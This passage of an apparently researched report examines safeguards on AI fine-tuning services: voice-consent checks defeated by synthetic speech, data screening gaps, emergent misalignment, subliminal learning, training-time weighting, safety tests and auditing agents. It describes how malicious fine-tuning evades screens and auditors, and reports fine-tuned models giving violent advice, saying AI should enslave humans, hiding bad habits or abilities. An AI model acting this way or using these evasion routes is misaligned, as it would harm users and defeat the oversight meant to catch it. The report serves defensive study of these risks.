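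The little public evidence of what the six companies have changed since mostly concerns Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes a new test of the service. Speechify had begun asking for a script reading as well as a ticked box, but its software accepted audio that didn't match the script. These are an advocacy group's allegations about one company. If they are accurate, the added step did not verify consent.

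ElevenLabs partnered with Reality Defender, which detects synthetic media, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Detection can help expose a copied voice after someone has used it, but it doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the copy.

### Error rates against synthetic speech

Speaker verification has low error rates when the impostor is another person speaking naturally. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a verifier's threshold so that it should accept only one in 10,000 impostors. When they tested it on synthetic copies of 50 Mandarin speakers' voices, made with three freely available speech-synthesis systems, it accepted 43.1, 56.2 and 82.7 percent of the copies, depending on the system.

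*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result with a different verifier. At the threshold where the verifier wrongly accepted 1.0 percent of real impostors and wrongly rejected 1.0 percent of genuine speakers (its equal error rate), it accepted 51.7 percent of the synthetic copies. At a looser threshold that let in 5 percent of real impostors, it accepted 89.1 percent of the copies.

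Neither experiment tested the checks that Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI use. Hong and colleagues describe their findings as a warning about commercial systems, but they trained the verifier themselves, and the other study used a single speech model. The companies may also run separate software to detect synthetic speech. Still, the results suggest a weakness in the basic method, because a good copy has many of the features that a voiceprint measures. A threshold high enough to exclude most copies would probably exclude many honest speakers too, because the copies' average scores in the Mandarin test were close to or within the usual range for two genuine recordings of the same person.

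Detectors also have difficulty with unfamiliar systems. The best one that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on speech from the systems that supplied its training data. The rate rose to 24.84 percent on a set that included speech from eight newer systems. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 39 of the set's 157 real recordings and missed about 42 of its 169 synthetic ones. Background noise also raised its error rate sharply, though training on noisy examples reversed most of the increase.

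*Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, recommends that the speaker read a new sentence directly into a microphone each time they give consent. This makes an old recording less useful for faking consent, but Hugging Face acknowledges that synthetic speech could still defeat the check. The Consumer Federation of America suggests having the speaker confirm consent from their own account. That would add evidence that doesn't depend on how a recording sounds, provided the service knows the account belongs to the speaker.

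### Why text is different

A voice recording helps identify the speaker, whose permission matters, and it is hard to remove the identifying features without making the recording useless for cloning. The hospital's discharge notes contain much weaker clues about who wrote them. A doctor may have favorite phrases, but notes often follow a template, and several people may have edited them.

Even a perfect test of authorship could identify someone other than the person whose consent is needed. For example, a doctor writes a medical note, but the hospital needs the patient's consent to use the private information in it. Removing patients' names also removes the most obvious way to link each note to its patient.

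A random sample also works better for a single voice than for a file about many people. Suppose nine in ten of the training clips said to be the nurse's came from someone else. If the check judged each clip correctly, the chance of ten random clips all passing would be one in ten billion. Now suppose the hospital's 2,000 notes each describe a different patient, and ten of those patients refused consent. A random sample of ten notes would miss all ten refusals about 95 percent of the time.

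| Part of the voice process | Could a provider use it for text? |
|---|---|
| A statement naming the person who agrees | Yes, but a file may need hundreds of statements |
| Consent for one company and one purpose | Yes |
| New consent when the purpose changes | Yes, if the customer can still reach the person |
| No training until the statement is complete | Yes |
| Random checks of the training data | Partly, by asking for the consent records behind selected lines |
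| Automatic match between person and data | Usually not |

A consent form for the hospital could name the patient, the hospital, the provider and the purpose, such as training a model to rewrite discharge notes. If the hospital later wanted to train a model for insurance decisions, it would have to ask the patient again. An auditor could pick lines of the training data at random and use the hospital's private list to trace each one to a form. The provider wouldn't need to see any names. Forged forms would still be a risk.

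The process would be simplest for text from one person. A newspaper that wanted a model to write headlines in a columnist's style could ask her to sign a statement containing the hash of the training file. This would improve on a voice match in one respect, because her consent would cover only that file rather than everything she had written. Her signature wouldn't prove that she wrote the columns or that she, rather than the newspaper, owned the rights to them.

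Microsoft's limits on use would be harder to apply to fine-tuning. In apps, Microsoft permits personal voice only where the customer controls what the voice can say, and it prohibits reading out open-ended content. A fine-tuned chatbot usually has to answer questions nobody wrote in advance, so a provider could approve the hospital's stated purpose but would have much less control over what the model produced.

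## What does screening the training data catch and miss?

Data screening means inspecting examples before training and rejecting harmful ones. Identity checks, signed files and consent recordings can all succeed without anyone reading the examples. Screening stops most openly harmful files, along with some that their owners consider harmless. It is much weaker when no single example looks dangerous, and two recent findings about how models learn suggest that this can happen in unexpected ways.

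### Scores and thresholds

A typical screen relies on a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. For each category of harm c, such as violence, the classifier gives a training example x a score, s(x, c). The provider sets a threshold for the category, t(c), and flags the example if it reaches the threshold in any category:

s(x, c) ≥ t(c) for at least one c

A lower threshold catches more harmful examples but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. The provider also has to decide whether to delete the flagged lines and train on the rest, reject any file that contains a flagged line, or reject only files that contain too many.

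The choice matters more as files grow. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless line in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. The furniture shop's file of 300 harmless lines would have a 26 percent chance of at least one flag. For the hospital's 2,000 discharge notes, the chance would be 86 percent, so a provider that rejected every file with a flag would turn away most hospitals with harmless files of that size. If the provider instead accepted files with flags on up to 1 percent of lines, the hospital's file could contain 20 harmful examples, twice as many as in Qi and colleagues' test. Deleting the flagged lines avoids both problems, but some customers need those lines.

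### Microsoft's and OpenAI's checks

Microsoft screens training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a category it calls hate and fairness. If the screen finds content above a severity threshold, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft documents this check for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Customers can't change the thresholds, which are separate from any filter settings they choose for their finished models.

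Microsoft doesn't charge for a fine-tuning job if the customer's data fails screening. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets dishonest ones try again for free. Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation and keeps only the final decision on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidential data such as a hospital's notes, but it may leave investigators with less to examine if a customer later turns out to be malicious.

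OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes the test after training in detail and the screen before it only briefly. A blocking notice from OpenAI, as posted by a customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, gives two possible reasons for blocking a file: it contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it is an attempt to create model outputs that would violate them. The words "too many" suggest that OpenAI tolerates some flagged lines, and the second reason suggests that it may also consider what the file as a whole would teach. OpenAI also scans images before training, according to its *Vision fine-tuning*.

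Screening works well on the most obvious cases. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's service flagged 99 percent of an openly harmful dataset and refused the job. A screen this sensitive would probably stop someone who typed out ten harmful examples without disguising them. It would also alert a firm to harmful material in an archive it had never read.

### Subjects the categories leave out

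A classifier can only score the kinds of harm it has categories for. The table compares Microsoft's four categories for training data with the 13 that OpenAI publishes for its test of finished models. OpenAI's guide has no separate list for training files.

| Content | Microsoft's four categories | OpenAI's 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to injure someone | Violence | Harassment/threatening; violence |
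| A handbook on fraud | No clear match | Illicit |
| A patient's private details | No clear match | Perhaps sensitive or highly sensitive data |
| Help with hacking | No clear match | Perhaps illicit, but the list doesn't mention hacking |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Perhaps violence | Perhaps illicit, but the list doesn't mention these weapons |

The gap in the last two rows is conspicuous because governments and AI companies worry a great deal about these subjects. An outsider can't tell from the lists whether a file about dangerous pathogens would fail screening. OpenAI's list includes advice that violates its policies, which could cover almost anything they prohibit, and either company may run checks it doesn't publish.

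These subjects are also hard to screen by content alone. A vaccine laboratory's protocols can resemble material that would help someone make a weapon, and a security firm's training examples can resemble a criminal's. The right decision depends partly on who the customer is and why they want the model, and a classifier given only the file lacks that information.

Early moderation tools missed even more. *BeaverTails* (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on pairs of questions and answers and found that it identified no harm in several categories, including terrorism and organized crime, violations of privacy, and drugs and weapons, which the paper attributes to the tool's narrower set of categories. The paper also found the tool oversensitive to some safe text. Among pairs about sexual content, the tool flagged 10 percent of those with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20 percent of those with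 answers from another model. OpenAI has since changed its moderation models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Customers' complaints

OpenAI and Microsoft customers have complained that screening blocks harmless files. Several had first run their data through OpenAI's public moderation tool. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every example the tool flagged, but OpenAI still blocked the rest. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer got no flags even at a very strict threshold of 0.001, but OpenAI refused to train GPT-4.1 mini on the file, though it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024), Microsoft's check reported violence in data that OpenAI's public tool had passed.

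If these accounts are accurate, the public tool does not reliably predict what the fine-tuning checks will accept. The checks may use different classifiers, stricter thresholds or information about the whole file. Results may also change over time. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reports that OpenAI was blocking nearly all of their jobs, even though they had used all the data before without trouble.

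Some customers had data that a screen could easily misclassify as harmful. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer tried to use SemEval 2018, a public research benchmark for detecting the political stance of tweets, and described it as mostly short political statements, some of them offensive. Another participant asked how anyone with 1,000 examples and a single flagged comment would "know what to change." A customer in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* made the same complaint after receiving neither a line number nor a reason.

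Screening can block even customers with special permission. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) wrote that her organization had approval to modify Microsoft's content filters, but its fine-tuning job still failed because Microsoft found 70 violent examples in the validation file, which is used to measure how well training is going. She said deleting the flagged data would not help because it was essential to the classifier her organization was building.

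This happens because, under Microsoft's documented design, approval to change the filters doesn't affect the screening of training data. One reasonable argument for keeping the two separate is that a company can switch a filter back on, while training changes the model itself. But a model that detects violent messages has to learn from them, and because the thresholds are fixed, its developer has no obvious way to get an exception.

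A provider could distinguish such cases better by checking which part of an example is harmful. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the target answer, not the message that comes before it. In Ayala's case, the violent text might be the message, and the target answer might be a single word, such as "violent." The provider could therefore screen the message more leniently than the answer, but couldn't ignore it, because a harmless-looking answer such as "yes, that's enough" can be dangerous advice, depending on the question.

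These complaints don't show how often the checks are wrong. People whose files pass have little reason to post about it, and forum readers can't inspect the files behind the complaints, some of which may have violated the rules. Estimating the false positive rate would require a random sample of submitted files and an independent judgment of each.

### Patterns across examples

A more basic weakness is that a model can learn something harmful from a file even if every line in it is acceptable. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a model on 5,000 letters to loan applicants. Each refusal is polite and gives a lawful reason, but the bank has refused nearly everyone from one district. A reviewer who reads the letters one by one finds nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only when refusals are compared across districts. The model could still learn to refuse people from that district.

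A classifier that scores lines separately has the same problem as the reviewer. Adding up its scores doesn't help if every score is low. Training uses all the examples to adjust the same parameters, so the model can learn whatever they have in common. The bank could find the pattern by sorting its decisions by district, but it would first have to suspect that the district mattered.

This weakness affects security as well as fairness. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on a collection of datasets built to make models harmful, and the tool flagged no examples in most of them. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, concluded that the defenses then in use, including OpenAI's, did not reliably prevent misuse of fine-tuning.

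### Emergent misalignment

The bank's model would misbehave on the task it was trained for, but training on one narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

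The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. But it also misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers to a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, for example by giving violent or illegal advice or writing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models barely showed the effect. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

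They also trained comparison models to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show similar misbehavior, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when the code secretly endangers the user but helpful when the user requested it for a lesson.

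A classifier that examined only the code would score both versions of the data the same, although only one produced broad misbehavior. To tell them apart, it would have to compare each answer with what the user wanted. Security flaws also fall outside Microsoft's four categories, so a provider would need a separate tool to find vulnerable code. That tool would reject the class material too.

Insecure code is only one example. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers found misaligned answers in up to 40 percent of cases after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. A provider can screen for these kinds of advice once it knows about them, but it can't easily list every kind of subtly bad advice in advance.

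It is less clear how often this would happen to an honest customer, because most of the experiments used data that was at least partly artificial. One study found broad misbehavior after training on mistakes made by people, but the affected models also tended to become incoherent. A software firm that trained a model on its old, badly written code might therefore get a model that was merely bad at programming. The measured rates also depend on the test questions, since misaligned answers became more common when the format of the questions resembled that of the training data.

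Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved broadly but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests, a more ordinary form of malicious fine-tuning, did not develop the same broad misbehavior. A provider that tested only for refusals might miss the insecure-code models' misbehavior.

### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, an expert could find something wrong with the training examples. But Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they call subliminal learning, in which the data appears unrelated to what the model learns.

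Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave one model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter deleted any answer that contained something other than numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 valid examples. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on these examples without that instruction.

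Finally, they asked the student 50 different questions about its favorite animal and collected 100 answers to each. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent before training to as high as 50.4 percent afterwards, with the model's default standing instruction.

Models can pass on other traits, including misalignment, in the same way as a harmless liking for wolves, according to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They warn that a politically biased model could pass on its bias through computer code or mathematical reasoning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that standard data auditing would not catch the signal.

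The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, and so the same starting parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher generates moves such a student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about. The proof doesn't establish how far the student will move over a whole fine-tuning job, or whether its behavior will change noticeably.

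Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters instead of using low-rank adaptation, which uses less compute and trains only a small add-on. It was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large. It also mostly vanished when the student's standing instruction differed between training and testing. For the wolf-loving student, the rate fell from 50.4 percent to 19.9 percent when they replaced its default instruction with one that called it ChatGPT.

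These limits offer a fine-tuning customer only modest reassurance. The furniture shop would normally use the same standing instruction in its training file and on its website, because it wants the model to behave as it did in training. Low-rank adaptation is also common. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its training method, so outsiders can't tell which of the limits apply to it.

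### Finding out which model wrote the data

If a file's contents reveal nothing, the provider may learn more from knowing which model wrote them. Earlier research, described in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026), located the hidden signal by comparing datasets written by "teacher" models with different favorite animals. The datasets are nearly identical if each teacher always chooses its most likely next token (a word, or a piece of a word or number). The few tokens that differ carry most of the signal, and most of the effect disappears if training ignores them.

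To make this comparison, the provider needs access to the teacher and to similar models with other traits. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore tested methods that need only the trained student, using three models and three animals for each. These methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a particular behavior, such as naming dogs.

The methods worked inconsistently. In one case, the best method picked out 10 percent of the tokens, and those alone could produce the whole preference for dogs. It worked less well for elephants on the same model. The methods were even less effective when the researchers removed entire examples instead of individual tokens, possibly because the signal was spread thinly over many examples. On one of the three models, the ranking of examples was close to useless for every animal except dogs. All the methods also require someone to name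 the behavior first, so a provider would have to suspect a preference for dogs before it could look for the data responsible.

Egan and colleagues, who are unrelated to the Egan and Heim proposal on cloud customers, found a way to search for an unknown trait. They take several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. Every job changes the copy's parameters in its own way, but the teacher's trait should leave a similar mark each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary from job to job, they estimate the direction of the trait as:

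û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

In simple cases, this amounts to dividing each part of the average change by its variance. Suppose that in three jobs the trait contributes 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 to the change in the parameters, while a useful skill contributes 2, 6 and 10. The average contributions are 1 and 6, so the skill hides the trait. But the variances are 0.02 and about 10.7, so dividing the averages by them gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out.

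The researchers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. When they did this, the model mentioned the hidden animal even in answers about other subjects. Removing the change suppressed the preference and barely affected the model's performance on its tasks. They tested seven new tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, and all the traits were preferences for animals.

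The method always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way and isn't necessary for the tasks. The biggest requirement for a fine-tuning provider is several varied datasets from one teacher, but a customer normally uploads a single file. To know which other files to compare it with, the provider would need a record of which model wrote it. The provider could then find other files by the same model or, if it had access to the teacher, generate them itself.

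A record of the data's origin can therefore reveal a risk that the content doesn't show. This risk is probably low if the teacher and student have different base models, but if they share one, the provider has a reason to look more closely, even at a file of random numbers. The signed source records that a hospital might use to trace a contractor's work could also identify the teacher's base model.

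Recording the model's name isn't enough. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving teacher differed from an ordinary model only in its standing instruction. China's 2025 standard asks companies to record the service and version, but these would be the same with or without that instruction. A useful record would also include the instruction and any earlier fine-tuning.

Records of a model's past answers would matter to many honest customers. OpenAI's guide recommends improving the instructions for a large model until it performs well, saving its answers, and training a smaller model on them. One of OpenAI's services stores answers for 30 days by default, so the company might be able to verify a customer's claim about where recent examples came from. OpenAI would have no easy way to disprove a false claim from a customer who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model privately.

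### Limiting what the model learns

A provider can also accept that some harmful examples will get past the screen and try to reduce their effect during training. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for doing this.

One defense is applied before any customer uploads a file. While training the model to refuse harmful requests, the provider also adjusts it so that small changes in its parameters have little effect on how well it predicts harmful answers. A harmful example then changes the model only slightly during fine-tuning.

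In the second stage, the model itself helps decide how much to learn from each of the customer's examples. For a message x with target answer y, the provider compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a standard refusal, yᵣ:

r = log [p(y | x) / p(yᵣ | x)]

If the message asks for something harmful, a well-trained model should consider a refusal more likely, so r is low. The provider turns the scores for a batch of examples into weights that add up to one:

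wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 1 and a batch of two examples scoring 2 and −2, the first gets a weight of 0.98 and the second 0.02, so training almost ignores the second. Unlike a screen with a threshold, this method doesn't reject any files, so a wrongly suspected example loses influence but doesn't stop the job.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama 2 7B with files in which 20 percent of the examples were harmful. Most files had 1,000 examples. After training, they gave the model 699 harmful prompts and used a separate moderation model to count the harmful answers. The task score measures how well the model learned what the customer wanted.

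| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Sorting news stories | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| Average | 33.6% | 7.0% | 62.6% | 63.5% |

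On the first three tasks, Antibody nearly eliminated harmful answers, and the model learned the tasks slightly better. On the mathematics task, the share of harmful answers stayed below 1.3 percent when 5 to 25 percent of the examples were harmful. In similar tests, Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers less than 1 percent of the time.

The result is much weaker for general instructions, the task closest of the four to training an ordinary chatbot. An older method, Lisa, did better there, with 11.4 percent harmful answers. The researchers ran this test only once and trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so it's hard to tell whether the kind of task or the longer training caused the weaker result. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

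Antibody and a conventional screen partly complement each other. Antibody's weights always add up to one within a batch, so they can't reduce the total influence of a batch in which every example is harmful. A classifier should easily reject a file made up entirely of harmful examples. The weighting is more useful when a large, mostly harmless file contains a few harmful examples that the screen misses.

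Combining methods from different stages also seems sensible because Li and colleagues found that defenses confined to one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks aimed at another. Antibody covers both the preparation of the model and the training itself, but its second stage depends on the model recognizing a request it should refuse. There is no reason to refuse a request to continue a list of numbers or help with a routine programming task, so the weighting would probably treat the data behind subliminal learning and emergent misalignment like any other examples. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, every harmful example paired an openly harmful request with an answer that complied.

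## What can tests of the finished model add?

A file that passes screening can still produce a harmful model, so OpenAI and Microsoft also test how the model behaves after training. These tests can catch lost safeguards, whether the customer removed them on purpose or by accident. But scores vary by chance, and a model that behaves well in tests can behave differently when a request contains a particular cue. An AI agent that examines both the file and the model catches more malicious fine-tuning than a standard test, though it still misses a lot.

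### OpenAI's and Microsoft's tests

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each of its 13 categories of harm, so it blocks a model that fails even one. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the test questions, which makes it harder for a customer to train a model just to pass but also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the test is.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), includes a job log for one version of GPT-4o mini. Training took about 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before letting the customer use it.

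When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were responsible. If the furniture shop's archive contained some abusive replies, the shop could learn that harassment was the problem, remove those replies and train again. A malicious customer gets the same help. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, because its categories may not cover everything that matters for their use.

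Microsoft tests the finished model in a simulated conversation, as it does with the original models. It looks for the same four kinds of harm that it checks for in the training data, and blocks any model that produces them above an "acceptable rate." It doesn't charge for training a model that fails. Microsoft gives more detail about a similar tool that customers can use on their own applications. In that tool, one GPT-4o model plays a hostile user and another rates the risk in each answer from very low to high. The check before deployment probably works much the same way.

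Neither company's categories clearly cover the bank's model, which learned to refuse loan applicants from one district. To find the problem, a tester would have to send the model otherwise matching applications from different districts and compare the decisions.

Sometimes the test itself breaks down. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers report errors in categories such as hate, including one customer whose training data was unrelated. In a log from *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, training finished and the service created the model, but the safety test hit an internal error on all three attempts and the whole job failed. This is the cautious choice when a test can't finish, but the customer lost a model that nobody had found to be unsafe.

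### Scores that change by chance

In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary for reasons largely unrelated to the customer's data. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instructions from the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each job with five random seeds, numbers that set random elements of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. In all, they tested 150 checkpoints.

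The test consisted of 440 unsafe instructions. Another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score was the share of answers that did. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| What changed | Effect on the harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same model, tested five times) | It still varied, and usually more after fine-tuning than before |
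| Random seed | In the most extreme case, it was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another |
| More passes through the data | It rose or stayed at its already higher level |
| Temperature, from 0 to 0.7 | The average rose for Llama, with no clear effect for Mistral |
| Answers written by the model itself instead of by people | It was much lower |

Scores of 0.73 and 0.82 would both fail any sensible test. Chance matters more for a model close to the pass mark. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks the model if more than five answers are harmful. If each answer has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of passing is:

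P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 100. The test would wrongly fail a model with a 4 percent rate of harmful answers about 21 percent of the time, and wrongly pass one with a 7 percent rate about 29 percent of the time. If a customer could take the test five times, the model with the 7 percent rate would have an 82 percent chance of passing at least once.

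With 1,000 questions and the same 5 percent limit, the worse model would pass less than 1 percent of the time. But a longer test doesn't remove the variation between seeds, because each training run produces a different model. A pass applies only to the model tested, not to the training file, so if the hospital trained again on the same discharge notes, the provider would need to test the new model too.

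A test result may also change because the provider changed something. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model trained on an earlier dataset had passed OpenAI's test, but that GPT-4.1 mini failed when they trained it again with the same data, seed and settings. They were training the model to plan data analysis, which isn't an obvious safety risk. A reply in the thread mentioned an update from OpenAI to prevent the problem and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. It didn't explain the cause, but the need for an update suggests that the failure wasn't just chance.

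Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. Unlike the open-weight models, it gave harmful answers less often on average after training than before. They take this as a sign that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or use. But a few of the remaining harmful answers were nastier than anything they saw from the original model, including a threat to kill someone for voting. A test that only counts refusals would miss that change.

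### An agent that audits the job

In October 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* proposed a more thorough test, in which an AI agent investigates the whole fine-tuning job. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with tools for the task. It can:

- read individual lines of the training file
- have other models summarize the whole file
- put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one
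- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues used
- adapt that test to something suspicious in the file
- write and run computer code

The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its evidence.

The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. They based eight on attacks from earlier research, including insecure code, numbers written by a misaligned teacher model, and a file in which only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. They trained the other five on harmless data, such as Alpaca, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, or 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The study ran more than 1,400 audits across all sets of tools.

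When the agent had all its tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, it raised the alarm in 90 of the 160 audits of malicious jobs (a detection rate of 56.2 percent) and in one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs (a false positive rate of 1 percent). The table shows how the detection rate depended on the tools and on how many false alarms the researchers accepted.

| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
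|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and summary of the file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

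Of these tools, the standard test is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft do, but it led to few detections on its own. The training file was the most useful single tool because the agent could use it to work out what to test for. In several attacks, the model seemed fairly safe until someone tested it in the way the attacker intended to use it. The summary helped the agent find the 1 percent of examples that were harmful, which it could easily miss when reading one line at a time.

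The 56.2 percent figure is fragile. A threshold strict enough to avoid the one false alarm would have caught only 10 of the 160 malicious cases. The researchers also used the same audits to set the threshold and calculate the result, and the harmless audits covered only five models. A provider with thousands of different customers could see a quite different false positive rate.

Some high scores for harmless models had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers were not very useful. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease, because it mistook the data for false medical information. The researchers acknowledge the deeper problem that a capable enough agent can talk even a harmless model into a harmful answer. The agent then has to decide whether the customer's training or its own persistence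 caused the answer.

The researchers don't consider the agent ready for commercial use, because attackers could still often evade it. It had the most trouble with subliminal learning. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might confuse it or mislead it about the data. They suggest longer investigations, multi-turn conversations, and access to the model's internal calculations.

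Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, ten agents with access to the file and both models each audited the job, and another agent reviewed their work and investigated further. This detected 49.4 percent of the malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would therefore cost at least $10, which is little compared with the average job but fifty times the $0.20 that Qi and colleagues paid for their fine-tuning job.

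The choice of model also matters. OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 percent when given only the file and questions, at a 1 percent false positive rate. Much stronger models are available now, so the same design might do better, although attackers could use stronger models too.

### Comparing the model with its original

Several 2026 studies look for changes that fine-tuning made inside the model or in its outputs. Their results aren't directly comparable with the agent's 56 percent because the studies use different models and measures of success.

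In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They train hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks. They then train a single small add-on that makes each copy report its habit when asked. A provider could attach this add-on to a customer's model and ask whether it has any unusual habits.

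The researchers tried this on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Another program condensed the answers into five guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 57.8 percent of the time, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden bad behaviors, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool.

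One correct guess in five is a lenient standard for a provider deciding whether to block a customer. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate, because the add-on often makes models report habits they don't have. For example, 33 percent of answers from two models that were hiding their abilities reported something of the kind, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from models with other bad habits. The method might work better as a source of leads for an auditing agent than as a reason to reject a model. It takes a lot of resources to set up, but few to apply to each new job.

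Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, doesn't need the model to write anything. The method runs the same prompt x through the original and fine-tuned models and compares their hidden states, the lists of numbers they produce partway through processing it:

Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

A filter removes changes that mostly reflect writing style, leaving Δĥ(x). The score is the squared length of what remains:

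S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

If the filtered difference consisted of just two numbers, 3 and 4, the score would be 3² + 4², or 25. A provider would average the scores over 10 to 30 prompts and compare the result with the average for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

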